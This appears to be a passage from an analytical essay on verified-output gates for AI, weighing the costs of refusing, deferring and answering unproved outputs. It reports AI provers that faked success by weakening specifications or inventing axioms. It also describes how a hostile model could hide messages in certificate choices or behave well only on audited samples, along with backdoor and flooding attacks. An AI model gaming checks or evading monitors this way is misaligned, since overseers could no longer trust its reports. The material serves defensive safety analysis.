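The prover may also tamper with the proof task. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes AI agents that reported success without a legitimate proof. Some left a placeholder in place of part of the proof, invented an axiom or weakened the specification. Others recovered the answer from the project's history. The researchers added a separate check against each kind of cheating. The Airlock prevents some of these tricks by rejecting unproved assumptions and writing the theorem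 statement itself.

A hostile AI could even hide a message in a correct output. In the divisor example, 84 and 30 have infinitely many valid certificates. By choosing among 1,024 of them, a model could send 10 bits to anyone who sees the certificate. The gate can prevent this by passing on only the answer, 6, but many tasks have more than one right answer, and the choice among those could also carry a message. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then convey at most one bit, by either giving the answer or declining.

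Defenders of the strict position can reply that every safety method depends on assumptions, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for doubts about the model. If the model's probability of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a safety proof for n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, that is 99% over 10 steps but only 90% over 100. They propose approving a system for a short period and then verifying it again, and this decline is one reason to do so. The premise about soundness therefore still holds in a weaker form. A sound checker stops nearly all violations of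 its specification, but this protects people only as far as the specification and the model are right.

### When refusing does harm

Refusal can cause harm. During the San Francisco blackout, for example, a driverless car that stopped and waited for confirmation could block an ambulance.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers three rules for programs: a program must never perform a forbidden operation, never let its published output depend on a secret, and eventually answer every request. A program that does nothing satisfies the first two rules but breaks the third, so refusing is itself a violation when a system has a duty to act. This duty is also harder to check than a ban, because watching a program long enough will reveal any forbidden operation it performs, but no finite period of watching can show that it will answer every future request.

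The best reply is to prove that the fallback is safe before the system starts, so that refusing an output means switching to a safe action. This works well for a rover that can brake, but less well when the fallback only delays the problem, as with an aircraft flying in circles, or when people depend on the task itself. In the travel example, the Airlock refunds the family's 300-euro deposit if the agent has not finished the job within 30 days, but the family still has no holiday.

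Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may fail to find a proof in time even if one exists. They want tests of such systems to count completed tasks as well as violations, so that "rejecting everything cannot count as a successful defense".

### Whether an unproved output deserves trust

As the divisor models showed, an unproved answer can still be very likely to be right. Pérez-Acle proves a more general result, which is that every sound gate with a finite set of checkable rules fails to certify some safe programs. One way to build such a program is to include a copy of the gate in it and give it these instructions:

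1. Search for a certificate that the gate would accept for this very program.
2. If the search succeeds, perform the forbidden operation.

If the gate certified this program, the program would find the certificate and perform the forbidden operation, so the gate would have approved an unsafe program. A sound gate therefore never certifies it. The program's search for a certificate then never succeeds and it never does anything forbidden, so it is safe even though this gate can never confirm it.

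Another example is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. A certificate for the program would therefore settle the conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote.

Ordinary programs rarely cause this difficulty. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. Sound methods certified 98.2% of them for safety and made no mistakes. For the rule about secrets, they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose status was known.

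The case for refusing every unproved answer is more convincing when the model may be hostile. An operator can estimate how often an honest model's unproved answers are wrong by checking a sample. A hostile model can behave well on the sample and save its harmful output for later, so the measured error rate is a poor guide to its next answer. Tegmark and Omohundro have hostile models in mind. When a model is honest but can't prove all its correct answers, refusing everything unproved can discard many good ones.

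### Comparing the three costs

If an operator has reasonable estimates of the risks, the choice becomes a comparison of average costs. Let p be the chance that the machine's unproved answer is wrong, and q the chance that a person's answer would be wrong. Let E be the cost of an error, R the cost of refusing, and D the cost of asking a person. The options then cost:

- Answer: p·E
- Refuse: R
- Defer: D + q·E

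The operator should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. This rule combines Chow's rule, which compares answering with refusing, and the deferral rule, which compares the machine with a person. The table shows four cases in which an error carries a loss of 100.

| p | q | R | D | Answer | Refuse | Defer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 10 | 4 | **3** | 10 | 6 | Answer |
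| 35% | 2% | 10 | 4 | 35 | 10 | **6** | Defer |
| 35% | 20% | 10 | 20 | 35 | **10** | 40 | Refuse |
| 35% | 20% | 50 | 20 | **35** | 50 | 40 | Answer |

The two values of p are roughly those of the divisor models that proved 60% and 96% of their answers. In the first two rows, a reliable person is easy to reach, so the machine should answer only if p is below 6%. In the third row, the person is less reliable and harder to reach, so refusing is best.

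In the last row, the machine should answer even though it is wrong 35% of the time, because refusing would do more harm. A stopped car might do 10 units of harm on a quiet street and 50 in front of an ambulance. But errors may also do more harm in an emergency. If E doubles to 200, the expected harm is 70 from answering, 50 from refusing and 60 from deferring, so refusing is best again.

The strict position corresponds to R = 0, meaning that refusing carries no penalty. Refusing is then never worse than the alternatives, however accurate the machine is. If refusing does carry a penalty, giving an unverified answer or deferring to a person can be better, provided the machine or person is good enough.

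A distribution shift can change every term at once. People may find the new cases harder, which raises q, and many requests may arrive together, which raises D. The shift can raise or lower p, because a lower proving rate may mean that the model makes more mistakes or only that it proves fewer of its right answers. An operator who reacts by trusting unproved answers less may therefore refuse many right ones.

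If there are too few reviewers, they should start with the cases where deferring reduces the expected loss most. With R = 10, D = 4 and q = 2%, the expected loss from deferring is 6. When p is 35%, the best alternative is to refuse, which has a loss of 10, so deferring reduces the loss by 4. When p is 8%, the best alternative is to answer, which has an expected loss of 8, so deferring reduces it by only 2.

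The rule also measures all the harms on one scale, although different people may suffer them. A passenger might accept a delay to avoid a small risk of a crash, but much of the harm from stopping would fall on the patient in the ambulance behind.

### When the error rate is unknown

After a shift, an operator may not know p and can't infer it from the checker's verdicts. If the operator can say how likely different values of p are, the decision depends only on their weighted average, because the expected loss from answering is proportional to p. Suppose E is 100, R is 10 and nobody is available to help. If p is equally likely to be 3% or 35%, the average is 19%, so answering has an expected loss of 19 and the system should refuse. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that p is 35%, and it is otherwise 3%, the average is 6.2%. The expected loss is then 6.2, which is less than R, so the system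 should answer.

An operator who can't estimate these chances could choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. If p could be anything, answering might lead to a loss of 100. If a person is available with D = 4 and q is at most 20%, the loss from deferring is at most 24. The loss from refusing is 10, so the operator would refuse. This supports the strict position only if the loss from refusing is known to be low. If that loss might be 60, the operator would defer under the same rule.

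The original Safeguarded AI thesis by Dalrymple points to a more flexible rule called minimax weighted expected regret. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in hindsight. Again suppose that E is 100, R is 10 and nobody is available to help. Refusing a right answer has a regret of 10, because answering would have caused no loss. Giving a wrong answer has a regret of 90, because refusing would have caused a loss of only 10. Giving a right answer and refusing a wrong one both have a regret of zero.

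| | Average regret if p is 3% | Average regret if p is 35% |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer** | 0.03·90 = 2.7 | 0.35·90 = 31.5 |
| **Refuse** | 0.97·10 = 9.7 | 0.65·10 = 6.5 |

The rule multiplies each column by a weight for how plausible that value of p is, and picks the option with the smallest maximum. If both columns have a weight of 1, the maximum is 31.5 for answering and 9.7 for refusing, so the system should refuse. If the operator considers 35% much less plausible and gives it a weight of 0.2, the maximum for answering falls to 6.3, so the system should answer. The rule is less extreme than using only the worst case, but its result depends on weights that may be hard to justify.

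Measuring p is often better. If each review costs 4, checking a random sample of 90 unproved answers costs 360 and would easily distinguish an error rate of 3% from one of 35%. If the true rate is 3%, each unnecessary refusal costs 7 more than answering, so avoiding those refusals would recover the cost of the sample after about 50 further cases. This works only if conditions stay stable long enough for the result to be useful.

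### Defaults chosen in advance

A moving machine may not have time to compare the consequences of each option, so engineers and regulators often choose its default action beforehand. The right default depends on what happens when the machine stops.

In software, refusal sometimes does little harm. Pérez-Acle cites the checker for eBPF, a technology for running small extension programs inside an operating system's core. The checker rejects any program it can't prove safe, including some that are safe. The operating system keeps running without the rejected extension, which the developer can rewrite.

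Aircraft need a fallback that keeps them under control. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets out an architecture for this, called run-time assurance. It covers complex functions that developers have not built to traditional aerospace standards, and designers can use it when they can't establish in advance that such a function is safe. Run-time assurance works on the same principle as the Simplex architecture.

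The 2021 edition of the SAE J3016 standard for automated driving defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A Level 3 system may rely on a person to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi, must be able to reach the minimal risk condition without that help. The definition focuses on crashes, so a car that stops safely in a traffic lane may satisfy it while blocking an ambulance.

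Medical devices need different defaults for different tasks. Software that checks eye photographs can refer a patient to a specialist when an image is unreadable. An insulin pump can't stop for long. US regulations for pumps that take commands from a separate controller require measures to keep treatment safe if the connection fails. A pump might, for example, return to a preset background dose.

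A default chosen in advance can still be wrong in conditions that its designers did not consider. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for several levels of backup. For example, a car could try to pull over first, and stop in its lane only if it can't pull over. Each level needs its own safety argument.

### Forcing a system to refuse

An opponent can exploit a system's cautious default. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilize a driverless car by placing a traffic cone on its hood. The attack needed no technical skill. It worked because the car responded to an unfamiliar situation by stopping and staying put until somebody removed the cone.

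Attackers can also target the certificate itself by tampering with a neural network's training so that its answers fail certification. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes doing this with a backdoor, a hidden weakness that a particular pattern in the input activates, so the attacker can trigger the fallback at will. The fallback may then have to handle every case, even though tests on ordinary inputs might suggest it will handle only occasional ones.

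An attacker may not need access to training to attack a gate that checks programs. Pérez-Acle's self-referring program is harmless, but the gate can never certify it. In tests with four simple gates, these programs were only about 940 characters longer than the gate's own code. An attacker who knows that code could write and submit many variants. If the operator passes every uncertified program to a person, the attacker can use up the reviewers' time without submitting anything dangerous.

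Suppose reviewers can examine 100 cases a day and normally receive 100 genuine ones. If an attacker adds 900 uncertifiable cases and the reviewers choose at random, they will reach only about 10 of the genuine ones. The attack therefore raises D in the cost rule. The operator may also release unproved outputs to clear the backlog, which would let a harmful one through. An operator should therefore decide before an attack which outputs stay blocked when the queue is full.

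Reviewers can be overwhelmed even when nobody intends it. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced the end of their reward scheme for security reports. Worthless reports, many written with AI, were taking up too much of their time. Most senders probably wanted the reward, so ending the scheme removed their reason to send reports, but it would not have stopped an opponent trying to waste the maintainers' time.

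Making the requester supply the proof is a stronger defense against flooding. In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, the agent does the hard work of finding a proof, and the Airlock only checks it. A bad request therefore takes the operator little effort to handle, provided that a rejection doesn't automatically go to a person. The operator can also limit how many reviews each requester may ask for, although an attacker with many accounts could get around this.

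These measures don't help a car with a cone on its hood, or a network with a backdoor that makes genuine inputs impossible to certify. For such systems, *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* recommends a fallback that can handle the full workload, and ideally a guaranteed limit on how often an attacker can force the system to use it.
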